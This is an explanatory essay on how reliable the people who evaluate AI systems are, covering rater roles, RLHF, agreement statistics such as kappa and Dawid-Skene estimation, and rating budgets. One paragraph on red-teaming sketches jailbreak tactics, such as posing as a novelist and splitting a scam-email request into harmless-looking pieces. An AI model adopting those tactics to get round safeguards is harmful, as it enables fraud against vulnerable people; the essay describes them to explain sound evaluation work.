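# How reliable are the people who evaluate AI systems?

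## Who judges AI systems and what their verdicts decide

AI evaluation means finding out how well an AI system works and whether it is safe to use. Software can do part of this, such as running code that a model has written or comparing a sum with the known total. Most AI output can't be checked this way, so developers pay people to read and judge it. People rely on these judgments being mostly right, because they affect what a model learns in training, the score buyers see when they compare it with its rivals, which dangers its developer guards against and, increasingly, whether it goes on sale.

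People who evaluate AI systems, called evaluators here, do four different jobs. A rater scores or compares AI answers, usually many short ones and usually without specialist training. A specialist grader has professional or research training in a field and grades AI work in it. A red-teamer tries to make an AI system behave harmfully so that the developer can find the fault before others do. An auditor, who may be a person or an organisation, examines a model or its developer and gives a verdict that others rely on. Job titles don't follow this division, and the same person may be called an "annotator", a "contractor" or an "expert". But the jobs differ a good deal in what the evaluator sees, how much time they have, and what happens after a mistake.

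### What each evaluator does

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the work of raters who help OpenAI improve ChatGPT. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes a whole conversation, without the username. A short summary of what that user has wanted from the chatbot before may appear above the prompt. The rater writes down what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and critiques several replies. Hundreds of contractors work on this project. Some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), and some of those contractors only check the others' work.

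Often raters have the simpler task of choosing between two answers shown side by side. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle and room for notes. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) hid which model wrote each answer and shuffled the labels A and B on every row so that raters couldn't learn to favour one model. Each rater had 450 pairs to compare.

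The time raters have for each task varies with the employer. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reposted a newspaper report on the people who rate Google's AI. One of them had 30 minutes per task until her employer cut it to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) recommended 10 to 15 minutes for each pair of long research reports, and the researchers flagged any pair that a rater finished in under three. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that a plain choice between two long responses took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, which is long enough to read both but probably not to look up what they assert.

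Specialist graders get more time per task and write more. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 followed a former journalist and content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took work with Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. She and several hundred others made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail the criteria that an ideal answer has to meet. One task took several hours, and someone else then reviewed the result. Developers can test code by running it, but they have no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so they buy professionals' written criteria to use instead.

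A red-teamer may work in the same chat window as any user, but has a brief from the developer, such as finding out whether a new model will help somebody write a scam email aimed at pensioners. The red-teamer might start by asking outright. If the model refuses, the red-teamer might ask again as a novelist who needs a realistic prop, then split the request into pieces that look harmless individually. A session may take an hour and a whole campaign several weeks, but there is no standard length. At the end, the red-teamer hands over the prompts that worked, the model's replies, and a judgment of how bad each reply is. A good record also includes the failed attempts, because without them a reader cannot tell whether the model is robust or the red-teamer barely tried.

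The auditor's job is the least settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it, for the most capable models, as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against the relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. For example, if a developer claims that its safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, an outsider without this access can only test the public product. An auditor could also examine the model's internals, read the records of how the company trained it and decided to release it, and interview staff. The auditor then writes a report setting out what was examined, how much confidence the findings deserve, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. Other outsiders may see only a shortened or redacted version.

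Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their private information, so the company being audited partly decides how long the auditor has. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way. At the lower levels, the verdict depends to a fair extent on what the company chose to disclose.

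### From verdict to consequence

A rater's choice has the longest way to travel. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a model to produce the answers that raters prefer. The reason for doing it this way, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, is that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, whereas people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. The procedure goes roughly like this:

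1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. This is a preference comparison.
2. The developer collects a large number of these choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected.
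3. The first model writes fresh answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, with no person looking, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The developer goes back to the raters with answers from the improved model, because choices between some other model's answers are a poorer guide to what this one needs.

In the usual version of the second step, the link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

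P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater chooses A is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The same formula shows how raters' mistakes affect training. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer a fluent answer with a wrong date to a clumsy answer with the right one, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by about 0.4 points, and the third step pushes the model towards answers of that kind. If the raters were merely careless and split 50 to 50, the two scores would be equal and the comparison would not push the model towards either answer. Mistakes that raters share are therefore worse than scattered ones, and no one can tell from the data whether raters share a mistake or a preference.

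Some of the detail in a rater's judgment is lost in training. Scales of five or eight points are common, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the answer to a binary signal when they train the reward model, so "much better" and "slightly better" can end up counting the same. The preferred answer also only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some ratings are never used in training. Google said in a statement carried by Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* that its raters' scores help it measure how its systems are doing but do not directly affect its models.

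Developers and researchers combine many specialists' grades into a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, OpenAI has hired people from many occupations to supply tasks from their real jobs, so that it can compare its models' work with a human baseline. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, ten wrong grades in the same direction move a model's score by five percentage points, which can be more than the gap between two competing models' scores. An error in the marking criteria affects more results than an error in a single grade, because it distorts the score of every model marked against those criteria afterwards.

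Developers use a red-teamer's report to decide what to fix. They may train the model on the requests that got through, put a filter in front of it, or restrict who can use it. Brundage and colleagues recount that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models, which the developers dealt with before release. If red-teamers miss a fault, the developer has no reason to fix it and may take its absence from the report as evidence that the model is safe.

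Audits inform decisions about whether to release a model and on what terms. Developers already tie such decisions to their own assessments. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) described the company's rules at the time, which required a model with a "High" score for a dangerous capability to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. An outside auditor may check the score, the safeguards, or both. Because developers keep changing their systems after launch, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion that was accurate when written can become misleading within days or weeks.

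### Consistent, right, or neither

"Can we trust the evaluators?" combines three questions. The first is about reliability, or whether the same person, or another person doing the same job, would give the same verdict again. The second is about accuracy, or whether the verdict matches the ground truth, which is the correct answer as known independently of the evaluator. The third is whether the thing they are judging has a right answer at all, which is sometimes doubtful.

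Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong, so agreement statistics cannot by themselves establish accuracy. For example, a model might draft a staffing plan in which 17 people working 24 hours each come to 418 hours, when the correct figure is 408. Ten raters might all find the plan clear and well organised, and pass it. Where a right answer exists, however, disagreement does prove that somebody erred. If one rater passes the sum and another flags it, one of them must be mistaken.

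Evaluators can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. For example, a user might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and the model might list them. One evaluator could read the list as advice that any parent might need, and another as instructions for making the gas. The developer can settle the matter by writing a rule, for instance that answers may name dangerous mixtures but not give quantities. There is then something like a correct verdict, but only relative to that rule. Even if evaluators apply the rule with perfect consistency, that does not show the rule is wise. If they keep disagreeing, the problem may be the rule's wording rather than the evaluators.

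People can disagree about tone without anyone being wrong. When a customer writes to cancel a dead relative's phone contract, some people prefer a brief, businesslike reply and others prefer one that opens with condolences. For open-ended questions like this, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gathered verdicts from many people on each answer, explicitly because several answers may be equally valid. A more common practice is to take a majority vote. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, at least three people judged each pair of reports, none of them could declare a tie, and the majority's choice went into the data. Voting works well for questions with one right answer, such as a sum, provided the voters don't all make the same mistake. But when people only differ in the tone they prefer, a vote records the majority's preference as if that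 reply were better.

Real assignments mix these cases. The guide that Cox obtained defines an excellent response as one that gives "helpful and accurate assistance" and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A rater who gives a reply a low score may have caught a false statement or may just dislike how it is written. The developer cannot tell which from the score unless the written critique makes the reason clear. Low agreement on such ratings could come from careless raters, facts that are hard to check, or ordinary differences in taste, and each would need a different remedy.

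### Why the question is pressing at the end of 2026

Using human verdicts relies on the intuition, which Lambert describes, that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This was easier to accept when models wrote worse than the people rating them. Models now do work that many of their evaluators could not do, and a rater with fifteen minutes and no training in the subject cannot check it by redoing it. The intuition may still hold for some tasks, since a reader can often follow a proof that they would never have found. It is much less clear that it holds for a long market analysis, where every later page can look sound despite a wrong assumption early on. Specialists are better able to judge such work, but it may become too difficult for them as well. Brundage and colleagues expect AI systems to produce solutions that are difficult to understand even for someone who can read a model's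 chain of thought, the running text in which it works through a problem.

Outside verdicts are becoming part of releasing a model. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). An executive order in June set up a framework for giving the government early access to the most advanced systems (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the framework and the promise are both voluntary, an American developer can in principle still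 release a model that no outsider has approved, though it is increasingly likely to be asked why.

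## How an evaluator's error rate is measured

There are two ways to measure how often an evaluator is wrong. One is to give several evaluators the same outputs and count how often they disagree. This is the usual practice because it needs no answer key and works on whatever material the developer has. But it measures consistency, and inferring accuracy from consistency requires assumptions that often fail. The other way is to give an evaluator outputs with known correct verdicts and count the mistakes. This measures accuracy directly, but someone has to establish the correct verdicts first.

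### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot outputs as safe or unsafe:

| | Rater B says safe | Rater B says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A says safe | 85 | 6 |
| Rater A says unsafe | 6 | 3 |

The two raters agree on 88 of 100 outputs, but a third who marked every output "safe" without reading it would agree with each of them on 91. A developer who used agreement rates to decide which raters to keep would therefore choose the third rater over the other two.

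Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by taking out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement rate. C is the rate at which the two raters would agree if each assigned verdicts at random, in the proportions they actually used. Both raters say "safe" 91% of the time, so by chance they would both say "safe" on 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8% of outputs and both say "unsafe" on 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8%. That makes C about 0.836, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. The rater who always clicks "safe" gets a kappa of exactly 0 with either of the others.

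Kappa is low here because nearly everything is safe, which is normal in safety labelling. The two raters flagged 15 outputs between them but agreed on only three of those. If each output had gone to just one rater, its label would often have depended on which rater got it, and a filter trained on the labels would have learned the raters' quirks. The problem is easier to see when agreement is calculated separately for each verdict, as twice the number of outputs that both raters gave that verdict, divided by that same figure plus the number of disagreements. This gives 170/182, or 93%, for "safe" and 6/18, or 33%, for "unsafe".

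*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing happening with real examiners. Two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which animals were fit to breed. They agreed on 53, again 88%, but 52 of those were passes, and kappa was 0.18. Agreement on the "unfit" verdict was only 22%. Kowalska and colleagues then recalculated kappa with the agreed verdicts split almost evenly, 27 to 26, and the seven disagreements unchanged, and it rose to 0.77.

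Some statisticians take this as a fault in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the complaint that two raters may both call most cases safe because they can tell that most are safe, yet kappa treats this agreement as chance. Two raters who each give the right verdict 95% of the time and err independently have a kappa of 0.81 if half of the outputs are unsafe, but only 0.45 if one in twenty is. Kappas from two datasets therefore can't be compared unless faults are about equally common in both. Labels such as "fair" for values between 0.2 and 0.4 don't help much either, and Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

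Several other statistics keep Cohen's formula and change the estimate of chance agreement. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient assumes that a guessing rater picks each category equally often. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1, which assumes in effect that raters guess only on hard items, and that hard items are rare when nearly all verdicts fall into one category. For the 100 outputs above, the results are far apart:

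| Statistic | Assumed chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | none | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

A developer who wants to look good can pick the most flattering statistic from this list. For work meant to catch rare faults, kappa's harshness is probably the smaller problem, because the gentler statistics again reward a rater who always clicks "safe". That rater scores 0.82 on Brennan–Prediger and 0.90 on AC1 with either of the two real raters, which is higher than they score with each other.

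Krippendorff's alpha suits large labelling projects. It calculates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled verdicts, so it can handle any number of raters, and it doesn't require all of them to see every item. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when several raters all see every item, and alpha when they don't. Alpha can also count near misses as partial agreement, so that a 4 against a 5 on a five-point scale lowers the score less than a 1 against a 5.

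For scores on a continuous scale, such as marks out of 100, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation. Scores vary because some answers really are better than others, because some graders are stricter than others, and because of noise. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + noise)

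If the three variances are 60, 25 and 15, the intraclass correlation is 0.60. Some versions leave out the graders' strictness, which is reasonable when only the ranking matters and every grader marks every answer, but misleading when different graders mark different models.

Averaging over several raters reduces the noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If single ratings correlate at r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by AI models, used the formula to decide how many raters to hire. In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39, but the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84, which means that another eight raters from the same pool would produce much the same averages. After a pilot on 30 drawings, the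 researchers used the cautious end of their estimates and settled on 12 ratings for each drawing.

Raters can also reach high agreement by following rules so detailed that the result no longer means much. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA research project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree, and succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

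### What agreement implies about accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement can be converted into accuracy. Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability p, and neither one's mistakes have anything to do with the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If the raters agree 73% of the time, then √(2 × 0.73 − 1) is about 0.68 and p, each rater's accuracy, is about 0.84. Agreement of 60% implies 72% accuracy, 90% implies 95%, and 50% implies that both raters are guessing. The equation also has a mirror-image solution, in which both raters are usually wrong, and only the assumption that they do better than guessing rules it out.

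Two raters supply only one agreement rate, so the formula has to treat them as equally good. With three raters there are three pairs, which is enough to estimate an error rate for each person. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) derive the solution in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*. If A₁₂ is the agreement rate of raters 1 and 2, and so on, then

error rate of rater 1 = ½ − √[ (A₁₂ − ½)(A₁₃ − ½) / (2(A₂₃ − ½)) ]

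For example, if raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the formula gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for raters 1, 2 and 3. When all three agreement rates are the same, the formula reduces to the one for two raters.

The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are independent, because people tend to fail on the same hard items. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example from a project one of them worked on, in which people marked names in text. The annotators all tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, and each shared miss counted as agreement.

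Suppose that two thirds of the items are easy, and each rater gets 90% of them right. Each of the remaining items contains a fluent mistake that most people miss, and each rater gets only 30% of those right. Overall accuracy is then 70%. The raters agree on 82% of the easy items and 58% of the hard ones, or 74% of all items, from which the formula estimates an accuracy of 85%. Their actual error rate is 30%, twice the estimated 15%, even though no rater copied another.

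Joglekar and colleagues checked their method on three real sets of tasks. In each set, workers all gave the same answer to some tasks but were divided on others, sometimes 52 to 48. The estimated ranges for each worker's error rate were still mostly accurate. In one set, though, the "correct" answer was the majority's, so the check could not detect mistakes shared by most workers.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a weaker result that holds even when raters make the same mistakes. Two raters who are both right must agree, so the probability that both are right can't exceed their agreement rate, A. If the raters have the same accuracy, p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right with probability at least p². So p² is at most A, and p is at most √A. With 73% agreement, accuracy is at most about 85%. It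 could be anywhere below that, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine it.

Xu and colleagues also use the ceiling on an average rater's accuracy to identify models that outperform the people who labelled their tests. They count a model as better than the average rater if its rate of agreement with the raters' combined verdict is above the ceiling. By this measure, several models for classifying text were already better in 2021. They must also assume that, where the combined verdict is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than to repeat the raters' mistake. This may well be false for a model trained on the same people's labels.

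### Testing evaluators on known answers

Someone who knows the right answers can count an evaluator's mistakes. When faults are rare, a single accuracy figure leaves out a lot because it doesn't separate missed faults from sound items that were flagged, and these mistakes have different consequences. The hit rate is the share of real faults that an evaluator flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the evaluator flags.

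Suppose a researcher hides 20 faulty outputs among 200, and an evaluator flags 14 of the faulty ones and 18 of the 180 sound ones. The hit rate is 70% and the false alarm rate is 10%. Overall accuracy is 88%, lower than the 90% the evaluator would have scored by flagging nothing. The evaluator's flags are still useful, because faulty outputs were flagged at seven times the rate of sound ones. The chance that any one flag is correct also depends on how rare faults are.

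Two evaluators can be hard to compare on these rates alone. If one has a hit rate of 90% with 40% false alarms, and the other 60% with 10%, the first may be better at spotting faults or may just be quicker to flag. To find out, researchers can ask both for a suspicion score on each item, say from 0 to 100, and compute each evaluator's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two faulty items score 80 and 40 and three sound ones score 60, 30 and 10, the faulty item has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. On the usual bell-curve model of such scores, the two evaluators above have the same AUROC, about 0.86, and differ only in how suspicious they have to be before they flag something.

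The AUROC doesn't depend on where an evaluator draws the line between approving and rejecting a model, so it is good for comparing skill but less informative about decisions. An auditor who ranks models quite well by how dangerous they are may still approve a dangerous one by drawing that line in the wrong place.

Known answers come mainly from planted faults and gold items. A planted fault is an error or bad behaviour that somebody adds on purpose, such as a wrong date in a summary or a hidden habit trained into a model. A gold item is an ordinary piece of work that already has a trusted verdict. Employers mix gold items in with other work to check the people doing it. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, uses "golden" tasks that experts have rated. In an online Stanford course whose data Joglekar and colleagues used, students first had to grade test assignments that staff had also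 graded, and only then graded their classmates' work.

A handful of gold items is not enough to judge a worker. Joglekar and colleagues compare a worker who got one task wrong out of three with another who got ten wrong out of thirty. Both have an estimated error rate of one third. By a standard method, the 95% range is about 6% to 79% for the first worker and about 19% to 51% for the second. Even with thirty tasks, the range is wide enough to include both a fairly good worker and one who is tossing a coin.

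Both kinds of test can also overstate an evaluator's accuracy. Gold items tend to be the ones on which experts agreed, which makes them easier than average, and the experts may have been wrong. The person who plants a fault decides how hard it is to find. If the fault is obvious, a high hit rate is weak evidence that the evaluator would catch the subtler errors that a capable model makes by itself. Evaluators who know that a fault has been planted will also look harder than they usually do.

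### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979 two statisticians, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, were working on a problem with patient records. Several doctors had taken the same patient's history and written down different things, and nobody knew the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. Researchers now use the method on raters. For safety labels it goes roughly like this:

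1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional truths. This gives an estimated hit rate and false alarm rate for each person, and an estimate of how common unsafe outputs are.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each output is unsafe. Raters who look accurate now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

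Taking each rater's error rates into account can overturn a majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter give a numerical example, restated here in terms of safety labels. One output in five is unsafe. Rater 1 flags 75% of unsafe outputs and 40% of safe ones, rater 2 flags 65% and 30%, and rater 3 flags 90% and 20%. Raters 1 and 2 flag a particular output and rater 3 passes it. The probability of this pattern is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 if the output is unsafe and 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 if it is safe. Multiplying these by the shares of unsafe and safe outputs, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 0.00975 and 0.0768. The probability that the output is unsafe is therefore only 11%, although two of the three raters flagged it. Rater 3 rarely misses an unsafe output, while the other two often flag safe ones.

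A rater who flags 90% of safe outputs and 90% of unsafe ones has no influence on the result, because their decisions don't help distinguish the two. A rater who flags far too many outputs, but flags unsafe ones more often than safe ones, is still useful because the outputs they pass are more likely to be safe.

Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on deciding which dictionary sense of a word a sentence uses, a task that trained annotators had found difficult. They covered 45 words and collected up to 25 crowdsourced labels for each sentence, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach. Most sentences received a label with high estimated certainty, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. They conclude that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

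That certainty depends on the method's main assumption, that raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose three of four raters wrongly learned from the same training session that a certain kind of medical advice is harmless. They keep agreeing on outputs of that kind, so the method rates them as accurate and marks down the fourth, who is right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that many later methods add refinements, such as the difficulty of each item, but typically keep the independence assumption. It proposes a method for language models that act as judges, using a model from the physics of magnets to represent how strongly their votes move together. This can prevent the votes of similar judges from being counted as independent evidence. If every judge shares the same mistake, however, their votes look just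 like votes for the truth, and detecting the mistake requires a correct answer from another source.

### Taking a vote

Most projects take the majority answer, which is simpler than using Dawid and Skene's method. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), for a total of about 78%. With five such raters, the majority is right 84% of the time, and with nine, 90%.

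If the raters always err together, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single rater. A vote can also lower accuracy, because it exaggerates whatever most raters tend to do. If three raters each have a 40% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right 35% of the time.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Take again the raters who are right on 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, or 70% overall. A majority vote of three such raters gets 97% of the easy items and 22% of the hard ones, or 72% overall, so the two extra raters add two percentage points. A very large crowd would get every easy item right and every hard one wrong, for a score of 67%, which is lower than a single rater's 70%. Hiring more people helps with careless slips, but for mistakes that most people make, the developer needs someone who knows better or a way to check the answers.

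Panels of machine judges also make correlated errors, which can reduce nine judges to the equivalent of two independent ones, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates. By the standard formula for averaging correlated quantities, nine judges whose errors correlate at r are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8r) independent judges, or two when r is about 0.44.

### How many raters an item needs

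Benchmarks typically have three to five ratings for each item, combined by majority vote. In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research trace this practice to research on labels for training models rather than comparing them. They tested whether it is a good way to spend a fixed budget. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, a developer can have 1,000 items rated once, 200 items rated five times, or 10 items rated 100 times.

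The researchers used a simulator because no real dataset has enough ratings to try all the combinations. They fitted it to five sets of real human labels, which covered toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive language and two questions about tweets on jobs. For each simulated item, the program draws a split of opinion, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", and then draws human ratings from that split. Model A answers from the same split as the people. Model B answers from a split with random noise mixed in, which makes it worse by design. The researchers tested whether a comparison on the simulated ratings would show that Model B is worse, with less than a 5% probability that equally good models would produce a gap that large. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times.

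The best design depended mainly on how the test scored the models. The table gives the smallest budget at which the test detected the worse model when the noise made up 30% of that model's answers. It also gives the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. The score in the middle column is how often a model's most common answer matches the human majority, and the score in the right-hand column is how closely the model reproduces the whole split of human opinion.

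| Labels | Matching the majority | Matching the full split |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive language | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

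Three to five raters per item isn't the best choice anywhere in the table. If the goal is to match the majority, it is usually better to spend the money on more items, and five raters are far too few to measure the full split of opinion. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that a test meant to reflect the range of human opinion often needs more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the developer divides them well.

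Majority-vote labels from small panels are unstable. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain comment toxic. A panel of three raters will label it "toxic" 65% of the time. If two laboratories each hire three raters, their labels will match only 54% of the time, and with five raters each, only 57%. When the majority votes "toxic", the comment also gets the same label as one that 95% of people find toxic.

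The table shouldn't be used as a recipe for designing tests, though. In the last row, 240 ratings per item out of a budget of 250 means testing the models on a single tweet. For chatbot safety, 80 ratings per item out of 500 means about six conversations. So few items can be enough in the simulator because model B has noise mixed into its answers throughout. A real model may behave well on nearly every subject and badly on two or three, and a tester needs many items to find those. Pandita and colleagues also say their laboratory couldn't afford to collect new ratings to check their results. The study measures only whether a test can tell two models apart when human opinion is the standard.

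Other studies of the same question have had mixed results. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for ranking translation systems, rating a set of translations once was a better use of the money than rating half as many twice. The results may differ partly because judgments of translation errors have more definite right answers than judgments of offensiveness.

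All these budgets may be too low. The *Forest vs Tree* simulator treats every rating as if it came from a new person, but real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. Someone strict about swearing is strict on all twenty comments in a batch, so those twenty ratings carry less information than twenty from different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real datasets while keeping track of who had rated what. On the toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to detect the worse model by majority vote rose from 500 to 2,500. Few developers could do the same with their own data, because most public datasets don't record which rater gave which label.

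## How consistently people rate AI answers

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers typically prefer the same one between 60% and 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This range has hardly changed since the first papers on RLHF. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with each other on 72% or 73% of pairs of summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reports 73% agreement among the raters whose choices trained the model and 77% among a separate group that OpenAI had not screened. Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls poor. Anthropic had chosen those raters for how well they wrote and talked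 with the model rather than for their agreement with other people.

These rates can't be converted into accuracy unless every pair has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently. Neither is likely for a question as broad as "which answer is better?"

Later studies found similar levels of agreement. For *HREF* (2024), four people with degrees and near-perfect approval records compared each pair of answers. Their agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 60% to 74% depending on the kind of task. The student raters in *RMB* (2024) agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful.

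*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a dataset built at the freelance marketplace Upwork. Professional writers wrote dialogues about everyday tasks, such as choosing a car or fixing a printer, and language models proposed the next line at each point. Five raters scored how similar each proposed line was to the writer's own in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable thing to say next. All five agreed on about 25% of items, and average kappa was 0.33.

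Requiring all five raters to agree is a strict test. If each rater independently gives the more popular answer to a yes-or-no question 76% of the time, all five will agree on only 25% of items, although any two will agree on about 64%. The UPHELD raters agreed most on the items that the researchers had added as checks, which were random lines and rewordings of the writer's own line. They could evidently recognise large differences, but disagreed about the smaller ones between competent models.

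Agreement can be nearly perfect when the question is narrow. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether a user's stated preference applied to a situation, and they agreed in 99% of 400 cases. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that nine people's scores for AI answers correlated at 0.97 on average. Correlations that high are unusual and depend partly on how much the answers differ in quality.

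### The same person asked again

To tell whether raters disagree because their tastes differ or because each of them wavers, someone has to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a study in which ten people returned after three days and compared the same answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They stuck with their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The 59% comes from 29 comparisons, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The researchers used only the clear preferences to build and test their reward model.

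These people were judging answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. Nobody knew better than they did which answer they preferred, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain why they changed their minds.

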